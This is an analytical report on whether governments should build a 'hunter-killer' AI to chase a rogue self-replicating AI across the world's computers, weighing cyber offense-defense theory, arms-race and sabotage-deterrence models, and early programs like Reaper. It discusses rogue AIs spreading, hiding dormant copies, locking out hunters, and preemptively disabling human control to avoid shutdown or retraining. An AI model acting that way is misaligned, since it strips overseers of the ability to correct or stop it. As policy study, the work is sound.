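Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on organisations and skills as much as on technology. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) accepts that complex systems contain more flaws, which helps attackers in principle. But an organisation can check software for common errors before releasing it, scan its own systems continually and install updates promptly. Unlike an attacker, it also has complete access to its own network. She attributes most failures of cyber defence to poor management.

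She was writing two years before Garfinkel and Dafoe, but her argument shows a weakness in their model, which assumes that a defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only a share *p* of them, the attacker has *A* × (*N* − *pD*) / *N* usable flaws. With 100 flaws, equal effort and 60 per cent of the defender's finds fixed, the attacker's total peaks at about 42 and falls only to 40 once both sides have found everything. If the defender fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds, the total never falls. An organisation that is slow to install fixes might therefore never reach the point where more investment helps it, even with an excellent AI searching for flaws.

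Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. The biggest expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside the centrifuges to damage them without being noticed. People generally don't keep that kind of knowledge on a computer.

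She concludes that attacks are cheap when the goal is simple and expensive when it is precise. This matters for the choice between Vermeer's two designs. Digital vermin only have to waste processing time. A hunter-killer AI has a more precise goal, such as deleting a disguised program from a hospital's computer without disturbing the software that runs the wards. It would have to do this on thousands of different systems, whereas the makers of Stuxnet could spend years studying one kind of plant.

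AI could weaken her argument, because she found that skilled labour accounted for most of the cost on both sides. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. A hunter that could do it in an hour would save a lot of money, but it would still lack whatever the hospital's engineers know and have never written down.

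Slayton also argues for weighing benefits against costs. She thinks Iran's nuclear programme mattered so much to both sides that the operation was worth the cost to the attackers and the defence was worth the cost to Iran. Likewise, a government that believed a rogue AI might kill millions of people would pay for even a very inefficient hunter AI. An unfavourable cost ratio would rule one out only if the government could spend the money on something that worked better.

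### Forecasts for AI

In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collects arguments about whether attack or defence has the advantage and considers how AI would affect each one. He concludes that there is no single answer, but expects AI to make systems harder to attack overall, provided that new flaws don't appear faster than defenders with AI can deal with them. He sees the main danger as AI becoming very good at finding flaws while organisations struggle to install the fixes, often because an update means taking a system offline.

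Lohn also lists ways defenders can slow an attacker. They can limit the speed of suspicious connections, or require a person to confirm before anyone deletes important files. They can run powerful AI on large servers, while an intruder may have to rely on a small program on the machine it has entered, or exchange very little data with its own servers to avoid raising an alarm. If a government's AI attacked a rogue AI on a computer the rogue controls, the government's AI would be the intruder, and the rogue could use such delays against it.

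In his May 2025 brief, Lohn thought layered defences looked promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. But by December he saw AI-assisted hacking as a sign that they were breaking down against attackers that adapt and operate on a large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarises an article of his.

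Numbers alone may not help an attacker much. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers. A CSET research summary notes that when someone uses either against a given target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed. If one copy can't get past a machine's defences, a thousand identical copies probably can't either. AI could change this by letting each copy try something different. That would help a rogue AI spread, and it would also help an AI built to hunt it, if the hunter's makers were willing to let its copies improvise.

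Withers thinks that AI had helped defenders on balance up to September 2025, because it let them watch large networks and respond quickly. He describes three developments that could reverse this, one of which is that the best AI is becoming expensive to run. If a thorough AI search for flaws cost $1,000 a machine, protecting 100,000 machines would cost $100 million, while an attacker who needed to break into only one of them could search ten for $10,000. A hunter-killer AI's costs would be more like the defender's, because it would have to search every machine where the rogue AI might be hiding.

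Another is that AI could carry out a whole attack without human help, from choosing the target to doing the damage, and without the communication link that can give human attackers away. In 2025 Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. Agents have since broken into several organisations' computers without anyone telling them to, so such a hacker now looks closer than it did then.

The last is unreliability. An attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage can use an AI that makes mistakes, but a defender whose AI deletes the wrong file harms the organisation it is protecting. Defenders in critical industries also have no standard way to check whether an AI tool is reliable enough to trust. A government using a hunter on its own citizens' computers would have to care about mistakes as much as any defender, so it would lose one of the attacker's usual advantages.

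The most recent of these assessments, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term and may later favour defenders. Attackers can use AI to find flaws, write malicious code and deceive employees in fewer, faster steps. Defenders have to check alarms, coordinate teams and install fixes without breaking anything, all of which are harder to speed up. In the longer run, defenders might use AI to inspect and repair their systems continuously, with a view of their whole network that attackers would find hard to match.

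This forecast resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but its reasoning is closer to Slayton's. Attackers gain at first because organisations adapt slowly, and nothing guarantees that those organisations will catch up. The National Academies also acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive tasks. The forecast is expert judgement, and nobody can yet say when the balance might turn.

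### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows what a hunter would have to achieve. All its numbers are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

Suppose 100,000 copies of a rogue AI are running and their number doubles every two days, which is a growth rate *g* of about 0.35 a day. A hunter removes copies at a rate *h* of 0.5 a day, which means that it deletes about 39 per cent of the existing copies each day. After *t* days the number of copies is:

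100,000 × *e*^((*g* − *h*)*t*)

Because *h* is larger than *g*, the number shrinks. It falls to a single copy after about 75 days.

That result depends heavily on the hunter's speed. If controls slowed the hunter by a fifth, the job would take about 215 days. If they slowed it by a little under a third, the rogue would spread as fast as the hunter removed it, and the job would never end. Vermeer worried that keeping a hunter under control would make it too weak, and in this example a fairly modest loss of speed is enough to make it fail.

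Now suppose that the hunter can't reach 1 per cent of the copies, perhaps because they are dormant on machines it can't enter. It clears the other 99,000 in about 75 days, and the government calls off the hunt. The remaining 1,000 copies then start spreading again at the old rate and are back to 100,000 in about 13 days. The government could avoid this by never calling off the hunt, but then the hunter, itself a self-spreading intruder, would run permanently on the world's computers.

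Patching lowers the growth rate, *g*. If the rogue tries machines at random and owners have patched half of them against the flaws it uses, half its attempts fail and *g* halves. Owners can also remove the rogue from their machines, for example by wiping them and reinstalling the software. The table assumes that owners working without a hunter clean about a tenth of the infected machines each day.

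| Response | Growth per day | Removal per day | Result, starting from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter, nothing patched | 0.35 | 0.50 | One copy left after about 75 days |
| Hunter slowed by a third, nothing patched | 0.35 | 0.33 | Copies slowly increase |
| Hunter, half of machines patched | 0.17 | 0.50 | One copy left after about 35 days |
| Owners only, nothing patched | 0.35 | 0.10 | Copies double about every three days |
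| Owners only, 90% of machines patched | 0.035 | 0.10 | One copy left after about 176 days |

Without a hunter, owners need to patch about 71 per cent of machines before the number of copies starts to fall. Even with 90 per cent patched, they take more than twice as long as the hunter, so a hunter could be worth having if a delay of weeks mattered. But machines stay patched after the emergency ends. If 1,000 hidden copies became active after owners had patched 90 per cent of machines, they would take about 133 days to reach 100,000 instead of 13, even if nobody removed any. If owners also cleaned a tenth of infected machines a day, the number of copies would fall.

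The calculation overstates the benefit of patching, because a capable rogue AI would look for new flaws as owners fixed the old ones. It might also use stolen passwords, which no software update can stop. And a patch keeps the rogue out of a machine but doesn't remove it from one it already controls. The calculation may also overstate the benefit of the hunter, because the row that combines it with patching assumes that the hunter can still get into every infected machine, which patching might prevent.

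### Keeping a flaw or getting it fixed

To enter other people's machines without their permission, a hunter usually needs a flaw that nobody has fixed. If its makers report the flaw to the software company, the company can issue a patch that keeps the hunter out. Keeping the flaw secret leaves it open to the rogue AI, enemy states and criminals. Slayton warned in 2017 that governments that stockpile flaws in this way leave critical infrastructure vulnerable to attack.

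Governments already choose between disclosing software flaws and keeping them secret for espionage and military operations. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it for review. Other departments can argue for telling the software company or keeping the flaw secret, and a board drawn from several departments and agencies decides. Officials consider how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations. The rules favour disclosure in most cases and require the board to review undisclosed flaws every year, although agreements with foreign partners can restrict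 what the government discloses. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described a similar process in 2018 that also favours disclosure by default.

A hunter-killer AI would fit these rules badly. A spy may need one flaw in one kind of phone for a few months, but the hunter would need flaws in nearly every kind of system a rogue AI might occupy, and the government would have to keep them secret for years for an emergency that might never come. Supporters could reply that the emergency would be so terrible that even a small chance of stopping it justifies the risk. This holds only if the hunter would succeed with the secret flaws and fail without them.

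The risk of keeping a flaw depends on how often other people find it. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2005 that attackers seldom find the same flaws as defenders. Ablon and Bogart's study, which Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the most sophisticated on the question so far, supports him but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a government keeps 20 flaws and each has a 5 per cent chance of being found by somebody else in a year. The chance that at least one is found that year is 64 per cent, and a rogue AI may need only one to spread. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws, the risk is much higher. The risk would also be highest when the government wanted to use its stockpile, because a rogue AI dangerous enough to justify a hunter would presumably be very good at finding flaws.

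If the government's AI used a software flaw to enter a machine, a hostile AI that observed this could learn the method and use it to break into others. The government could release a patch for the flaw when it launched its AI, so that owners could protect machines the hostile AI had not reached. But the hostile AI could install the same patch on the machines it held and lock the government's AI out.

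The conflict is less severe if flaws are as plentiful as Withers believes. A good hunter could then find new ones when it needed them, so its makers would lose little by disclosing those they already had. Disclosure would also achieve less, since the rogue could find new flaws too. Secrecy matters most when flaws are rare, but that is also when each patch does the most to stop a rogue from spreading. The case for a stockpile is therefore strongest when flaws are rare, others are unlikely to find them, and the hunter is the only remedy. All three could hold at once, but the second is hard to believe if the rogue is very capable.

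Slayton suggests a way for governments to keep offensive skills without stockpiling software flaws. Attackers and defenders need much the same expertise, and one of the best ways to protect a network is to attack it with the owner's permission. A government could train its agents on its own systems, report every flaw they found, and still have people and software able to break into computers. It would have fewer secret ways into other computers when an emergency began, but the rogue AI would also have fewer machines it could break into.

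### When offence would be the only workable defence

If defenders can find nearly all the flaws in important systems and fix them quickly, a rogue AI will have trouble spreading. A hunter AI will have trouble following it, but will also have much less to do. Money is then better spent on patching, which would also protect people against criminals and hostile states every day, whereas a hunter would be useful only in a rare emergency.

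If break-ins are easy and organisations fix flaws slowly, a rogue AI could spread faster than owners could clean their machines. The case for a hunter AI is strongest here, but to work, the hunter must remove copies faster than they multiply, reach almost all of them, and close the flaw on each machine it cleans, or the rogue will return. Ordinary shutdowns must also have failed or be unacceptable, since otherwise there would be a defence that doesn't require a hunter.

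A worse possibility for the hunter is that a rogue AI fixes the flaws in the computers it breaks into, making them hard to enter even though most others are easy. Break-ins would then look easy in every statistic, but the hunter would still fail. This seems quite plausible for a highly capable rogue AI, which would have good reason to keep others out. Patching computers beforehand would help by leaving the rogue fewer to take.

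An attack by an enemy state's AI may depend on a few command servers or data centres. A defender that disabled those could stop the attack without finding every copy of the AI, so easy break-ins make offence much more useful against a state than against a rogue AI. Easy break-ins may also make states more willing to attack each other. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* uses a model of two states to argue that a moderate advantage for attackers is the worst case, because states must then arm heavily to deter attacks and any wars they do fight are large.

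If flaws are inexhaustible, patching can't keep up and some of the money should go elsewhere. Lohn recommends funding software whose makers can prove mathematically that certain attacks are impossible, even for a very advanced AI. Only a few small pieces of software and hardware meet that standard today, so it would take years to protect much of the world's infrastructure this way. He also wants governments to fund ways of updating systems without switching them off, because having to switch them off is one of the main reasons organisations leave known flaws open. Both measures would make it harder for a rogue AI to spread, without requiring the government to leave anyone's computer vulnerable.

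## Theory: arms races, deterrence and striking first

Many supporters of offensive AI start from the fact that patching makes a country harder to attack but doesn't stop a rival from building a weapon. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, make the case forcefully in *Beyond Belief*, an essay about "empowered military AI", meaning AI that makes lethal decisions independently. The essay isn't about a rogue AI, but much of its argument would apply to any weapon that a rival might build first.

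Hill and Gerras accept that there is a compelling moral case against such systems, but they answer that moral objections have a "dismal record" of stopping horrible weapons. War Room, the War College's online journal, lists the crossbow, the landmine, the submarine and the bomber among weapons that militaries used despite moral unease. There are exceptions. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban lasers meant to blind people, before any army had made them a standard weapon, and the United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. But American officials doubted that biological weapons had much military value, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme. They are probably right that moral objections alone won't stop governments from building a weapon they consider useful.

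Some writers give three reasons to expect Russia and China to build military AI. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, so AI could replace missing soldiers. Their governments, being authoritarian, may also prefer machines to soldiers who could join a coup. And both countries fear an American lead. The third reason also applies to an AI built to fight a hostile AI, but the first two barely do, because such an AI would replace few soldiers and couldn't protect a ruler from the rest of the army.

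Hill and Gerras want the United States to negotiate safety controls with allies and possible adversaries, rather than enter an unregulated race. They think governments are better at limiting a weapon once both sides have it. "There is no seat at the arms control table without arms," they write. This argument works for missiles, which each side can count and trade away. It works much less well for a secret hacking agent, because its owner can't show it to the other side without revealing how it gets in.

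They would let tests decide whether military AI can beat the best human experts. But they would accept a negative answer only after spending what they expect to be decades and hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States would be deep in an arms race long before a disappointing test could change the policy.

Supporters also say that a state without the weapon cannot deter one that has it. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns against such agents but explains why states might want them for deterrence, for example as a "cyber dead hand". This automated system would retaliate without human input if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut the country off from cyberspace. To be reliable, it would have to keep running without orders and resist removal. If it retaliated by mistake, its makers would have to stop a system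 much like the rogue AI that a hunter-killer is meant to fight.

Deterrence doesn't require a matching weapon, because a state can threaten one kind of harm to prevent another. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid, though the threat may not be the reason. Such threats wouldn't deter a rogue AI that has no cities or citizens to protect.

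### The security dilemma

A rival's decision to build may depend on what the first state does, though Hill and Gerras treat it as nearly fixed. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to arm in turn. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the classic analysis in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

The table shows two states deciding whether to build offensive AI. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

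| | State B holds back | State B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **State A builds** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both states do best if neither builds, but A will hold back only if it is fairly confident that B will too. If *q* is the chance that B builds, holding back gives A an average payoff of 4(1 − *q*), and building gives it 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. Holding back is better as long as *q* is below one half. Above that, A builds out of fear, even though it does not want to attack anyone.

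If the reward for building alone rises from 3 to 5, A should build whether or not B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each instead of the 4 they would get if neither built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it describes states that want to dominate each other, while the original table describes states that only want to be safe. Hill and Gerras's advice follows from the prisoner's dilemma, but between states that only want safety, it may create the rival it was meant to counter.

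Jervis showed that it matters a great deal whether a state can tell offensive systems from defensive ones. Suppose A knows that B is working on AI for cyber operations and puts the chance that it is a weapon at 60 per cent. If the two kinds of system look different, A can check, and hold back in the 40 per cent of cases where B is only protecting itself. If they look the same, A builds every time, because 60 per cent is above the threshold for building, and its average result falls from 2.2 to 1.8. A peaceful B then sees A arming and has good reason to arm as well.

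The worst of Jervis's four combinations, which he called doubly dangerous, is when attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. If the two look the same but defence has the advantage, states can still alarm each other, but each can protect itself in a way the other can tolerate. If attack has the advantage but the two look different, a peaceful state can buy defensive systems without alarming others, although an aggressor may still attack. States are safest when defence has the advantage and can be told apart from attack.

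A system that blocks intruders on a government's own network is fairly easy to recognise as defensive, at least for anyone who can inspect it. A hunter-killer AI isn't, because it must break into other people's computers, and a foreign government would have only its owner's word that it would attack nothing but a rogue AI. The owner could offer to show the code as proof, but a rival that learned which flaws the AI used could fix or exploit them, which might ruin the tool.

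In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think this problem affects AI in general. Civilian and military versions often work identically, so checking that a rival kept a promise would expose the rival's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware. That might work for a drone's targeting system, but it would hardly suit an agent like the one the US Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, which is meant to go unnoticed.

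A state can also change the table by improving its defences. Suppose A patches its networks so well that it would suffer much less if only B built, and its result in that case rises from 0 to 2. Holding back is now better for A whatever B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The claim that rivals will build anyway is then no longer a reason for A to build. Real defences may not be good enough to have this effect, particularly in the near term.

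### A race between several teams

The payoff table leaves out how carefully each side builds. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how carefully teams choose to work when they are competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other.

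Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety level to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. It then gets about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than this:

*s* = Δ / *e* (or 1, if Δ is larger than *e*)

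With total enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams instead chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), again up to a maximum of 1. The next table shows the results of both formulas with total enmity and *μ* = 1.

| Average chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
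|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin over the next team shrinks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that information also tends to increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind cuts more corners than one that can only guess. Less hostility reduces the danger. With two fully informed teams, halving *e* lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent.

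Nobody can measure *μ* or *e* for real governments, so the precise figures matter less than their direction. The model assumes that the winner takes everything, which is more plausible for the first superintelligence than for a hunter-killer AI. A government that finished second would still have a hunter it could use, so the pressure to rush would be weaker. But if Vermeer is right that controls weaken a hunter, a government that feared a rival's version would still be tempted to remove those controls.

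The race model's result on information complicates the case for openness between rivals. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, another contributor, considers the speed itself dangerous and says AI companies are already cutting corners on safety. Openness might reduce the risk of war through miscalculation, which is Kreps's main concern, but increase the risk of AI accidents, which is what the race model covers. Agreements that made the rivals less hostile should reduce both risks.

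### Deterrence without retaliation

Nuclear-armed states have avoided attacking each other partly because each expects the victim to hit back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. Striking first makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

*V\** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage it would do in return, and *I* is a fixed cost of acting. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. At a 10 per cent chance, the prize must exceed 910. States therefore hide missiles in submarines to keep *π* low.

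The paper argues that nothing comparable restrains a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Waiting would supposedly be no safer than racing, because the first state to have AGI would dominate so completely that the loser couldn't strike back, and the loser would also be ruined if the winner lost control of its AI.

This depends on how complete the domination is. James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network, and the attacker couldn't rehearse the strike in realistic conditions. If Fearon is right, the loser of the AI race could still retaliate. But Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same volume that leaders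 may attack because they believe a rival is about to disarm them, whether or not the rival could do so.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that no great power would let a rival race towards superintelligence unopposed, because it could trust neither the rival's promises nor the rival's control over the AI. Each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it was finished. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of making the project fail.

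The threats escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To limit escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to discuss which activities would provoke an attack, accept inspections, and build data centres far from cities. Their main example of an activity that would provoke an attack is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

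Critics doubt that states would detect a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies can track chips and data centres, but that a better algorithm may leave them very little to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model it had developed for much less than American frontier models cost. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might also mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Each state may also conclude that it should attack first, because a rival that suspects it of building superintelligence would attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

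Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve that information. They add that most projections allow months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. The comparison with an unregulated race is fair, but a false alarm does more harm when the agreed response is sabotage, and inspections may be hard to obtain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that to get inspections, a state would have to threaten attacks over a red line it couldn't yet monitor without them. MIRI favours stopping the development of superintelligence altogether, so it wants red lines much earlier, at chip production or the concentration of computing power.

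The red line is also unclear. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has succeeded partly because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could keep automating a little more without ever giving its rival a clear occasion to attack. MIRI notes that a model that gets better at ordinary programming probably also gets better at AI research.

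Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work, citing the one they believe protects the American power grid, and that mild sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that has gone too far. But it works as a warning only if the victim can distinguish it from an accident and work out who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, which is true of sabotage meant to wreck a project but hardly applies when the aim is to warn its owner.

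Even successful sabotage may not stop a project whose computers are spread over many sites. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet hit only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. AI chips may vary in design and belong to different organisations, and operators who notice an attack can switch off other machines before it reaches them. If the attackers corrupt a training run, the developer can return to an earlier saved version. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects currently need enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and that protecting them would take much time and effort and make the developer much less competitive. Their reply is strong while training remains concentrated, but will weaken if developers learn to spread it out.

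Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage might make war between states less likely but a rogue AI more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI development in ways a rival could see as drastic escalation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says supporters of MAIM might have to recommend that developers stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see into their projects and sabotage them. Thieves could use the same weaknesses to steal a model.

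Escalation is the hardest objection to answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, only threats of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion because the stakes are so high. A state that expected either to rule the world or be ruled might accept a delay and carry on, so its rivals would have to threaten punishment far beyond the AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the real aggression is the attempt to dominate through superintelligence. In their view, a state that kept racing despite repeated warnings would reveal its intentions, so others could justify stronger measures. This may explain why governments would fight, but it doesn't show how they would stop the conflict from escalating.

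Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months, using the case of an American lead. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that China would then take sabotage far enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The three figures are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent, while lowering each by ten would give 15.

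MAIM is an argument for having some means of sabotage, but this needn't be AI, and its targets are known buildings with known owners. It is a much weaker argument for a hunter-killer AI, which would have to chase copies of a rogue AI across the world. A hunter-killer able to defeat a very capable rogue might itself cross a rival's red line, because the rival would see a powerful autonomous AI built to break into computers. Some RAND analysts prefer ways of staying safe that don't depend on threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for a tougher AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States can avoid disaster whoever leads in AI.

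### When the other side is an AI

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, apply the same reasoning to people and machines in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They imagine a capable AI whose goals differ from those of its makers. People who discover this will want to switch it off or retrain it, which would stop it from achieving its goals. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to disable human control before people act. People can foresee that too, so they have reason to act even sooner. Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

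A promise of peace alone wouldn't solve this, because neither side could rely on it. People who spared the AI today could delete it tomorrow. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving such AIs basic legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. The AI could then sell its work and keep the proceeds. Many small exchanges would together make peace worth more to both sides than a risky attack.

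For an AI of this kind, a hunter-killer would make the first-strike problem worse. It would increase the chance of winning a fight, but would also give the AI stronger grounds to expect one. A small calculation shows what the hunter would have to achieve. Suppose that building it raises the chance of an AI attack from *p* to *p′* and reduces the damage from an attack to a fraction *r* of what it would have been. The hunter reduces the expected damage only if

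*r* < *p* / *p′*

If the chance rises from 10 to 20 per cent, the hunter must prevent more than half the damage to do any net good. This doesn't count the money it costs or the risk that it escapes.

A rogue AI that doesn't bargain might fall outside the argument, depending on why it doesn't. A program that copies itself because of some flaw in its training may have no expectations about human behaviour, in which case neither restraint nor threats would affect whether it attacks. The chance of attack then stays at *p* whatever people build, so the first-strike argument no longer applies, and what matters is whether the hunter works and what else it breaks. This is the easiest kind of rogue for supporters of a hunter to justify attacking, but it may also be the easiest to stop by other means, since it wouldn't prepare for a shutdown.

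Another AI might plan well and still refuse to bargain, because its goal leaves nothing to trade or because it doesn't believe human promises. It would still expect to be attacked and so have an incentive to strike first, which legal rights would do little to remove. An AI that is still weak might hide instead of fighting, and store dormant copies of the kind Gruetzemacher describes. Announcing a hunter AI would give it more reason to hide early.

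Bargaining would be difficult even with a rogue AI that wanted to bargain if it ran as thousands of separate copies. Salib and Goldstein's contracts need a party that can keep its promises, but a deal with one copy might not bind the others, and people couldn't easily check whether it did. People would have the strongest reason to attack when they believed the AI was growing stronger every day, since any agreement would become less attractive to it as it grew.

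The argument is therefore most useful before an escape, when an AI is still under its developer's control and both sides can gain from dealing with each other. Vermeer's hunter would be used later, once the authorities have judged that the AI is about to cause a catastrophe. But a government must build the hunter years earlier, and AI systems still under human control could learn of it from the news or from their training data. Theory can't settle whether this would change how they behave.

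### Bengio's defensive laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has proposed a middle course between building such systems alone and not building them. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, he argued that regulation and treaties might fail to prevent a rogue AI, so people should also prepare countermeasures, probably including AI systems. He wanted a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries to do the research under tight security and multilateral oversight.

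The design includes several laboratories so that a single accident or seizure of power wouldn't leave the world without a defence. If one laboratory lost control of a system, the others could resist it. Secrecy would stop a rogue AI from studying the countermeasures beforehand. Non-profit status and shared oversight would make it harder for a company or government to turn the work into a product or a weapon.

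In the race model, the proposal has mixed effects. Several laboratories would count as several teams, which should increase the danger. But members that shared their results would have much less reason to rush, because one member's success would protect them all. This lower enmity could easily matter more than the extra teams, though it would help only between members. If China stayed out, it would see a group of foreign governments developing tools to break into computers, and would have the same reason for alarm as if one government were developing them alone.

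Oversight also can't stop researchers from using what they learn elsewhere. Someone who had trained an agent to remove a rogue AI from someone else's computer could return to their own country and help its cyber command attack a power station. The laboratories could reduce this risk by working on isolated test networks, reporting the flaws they found and concentrating on detection and repair. They could also run the trials that Vermeer's analysis lacks, without releasing a hunter. Every site would still need to guard against theft and harm from its own experiments.

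Deciding to use a countermeasure would be harder than developing it. A multilateral board might still be arguing while a rogue AI doubled its copies every two days. But if any single member could release the countermeasure, the board would have little control over it. Governments would have to agree in advance on what evidence justified a release, whose machines the countermeasure could enter and who could recall it.

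## History: programs sent to destroy other programs, and weapons that escaped

Nobody is known to have released an AI to destroy another AI, but people have been writing programs to destroy other programs since the early 1970s. Governments have deleted malicious software from thousands of private computers under court orders, and have lost control of some of their own cyberweapons. These cases are the closest we have to a field trial of an AI built to destroy other AIs, but there are few of them and none had a control group.

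### From Reaper to Welchia

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote a program called Creeper. It moved between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and printed a message daring people to catch it. His colleague Ray Tomlinson changed it so that it sometimes copied itself, then wrote Reaper to find the copies and shut them down. Tomlinson recalled in OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* that Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines and never caused any problems.

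Reaper's task was easy. Reaper and Creeper both travelled through a system that the machines' operators had agreed to install, so Reaper never had to break in. A program like this also needs a way to detect when it has finished, and Reaper could simply visit all 28 machines. When the interviewer suggested a modern Reaper to clean up viruses, Tomlinson said he had considered it for about 45 seconds and didn't think it was practical.

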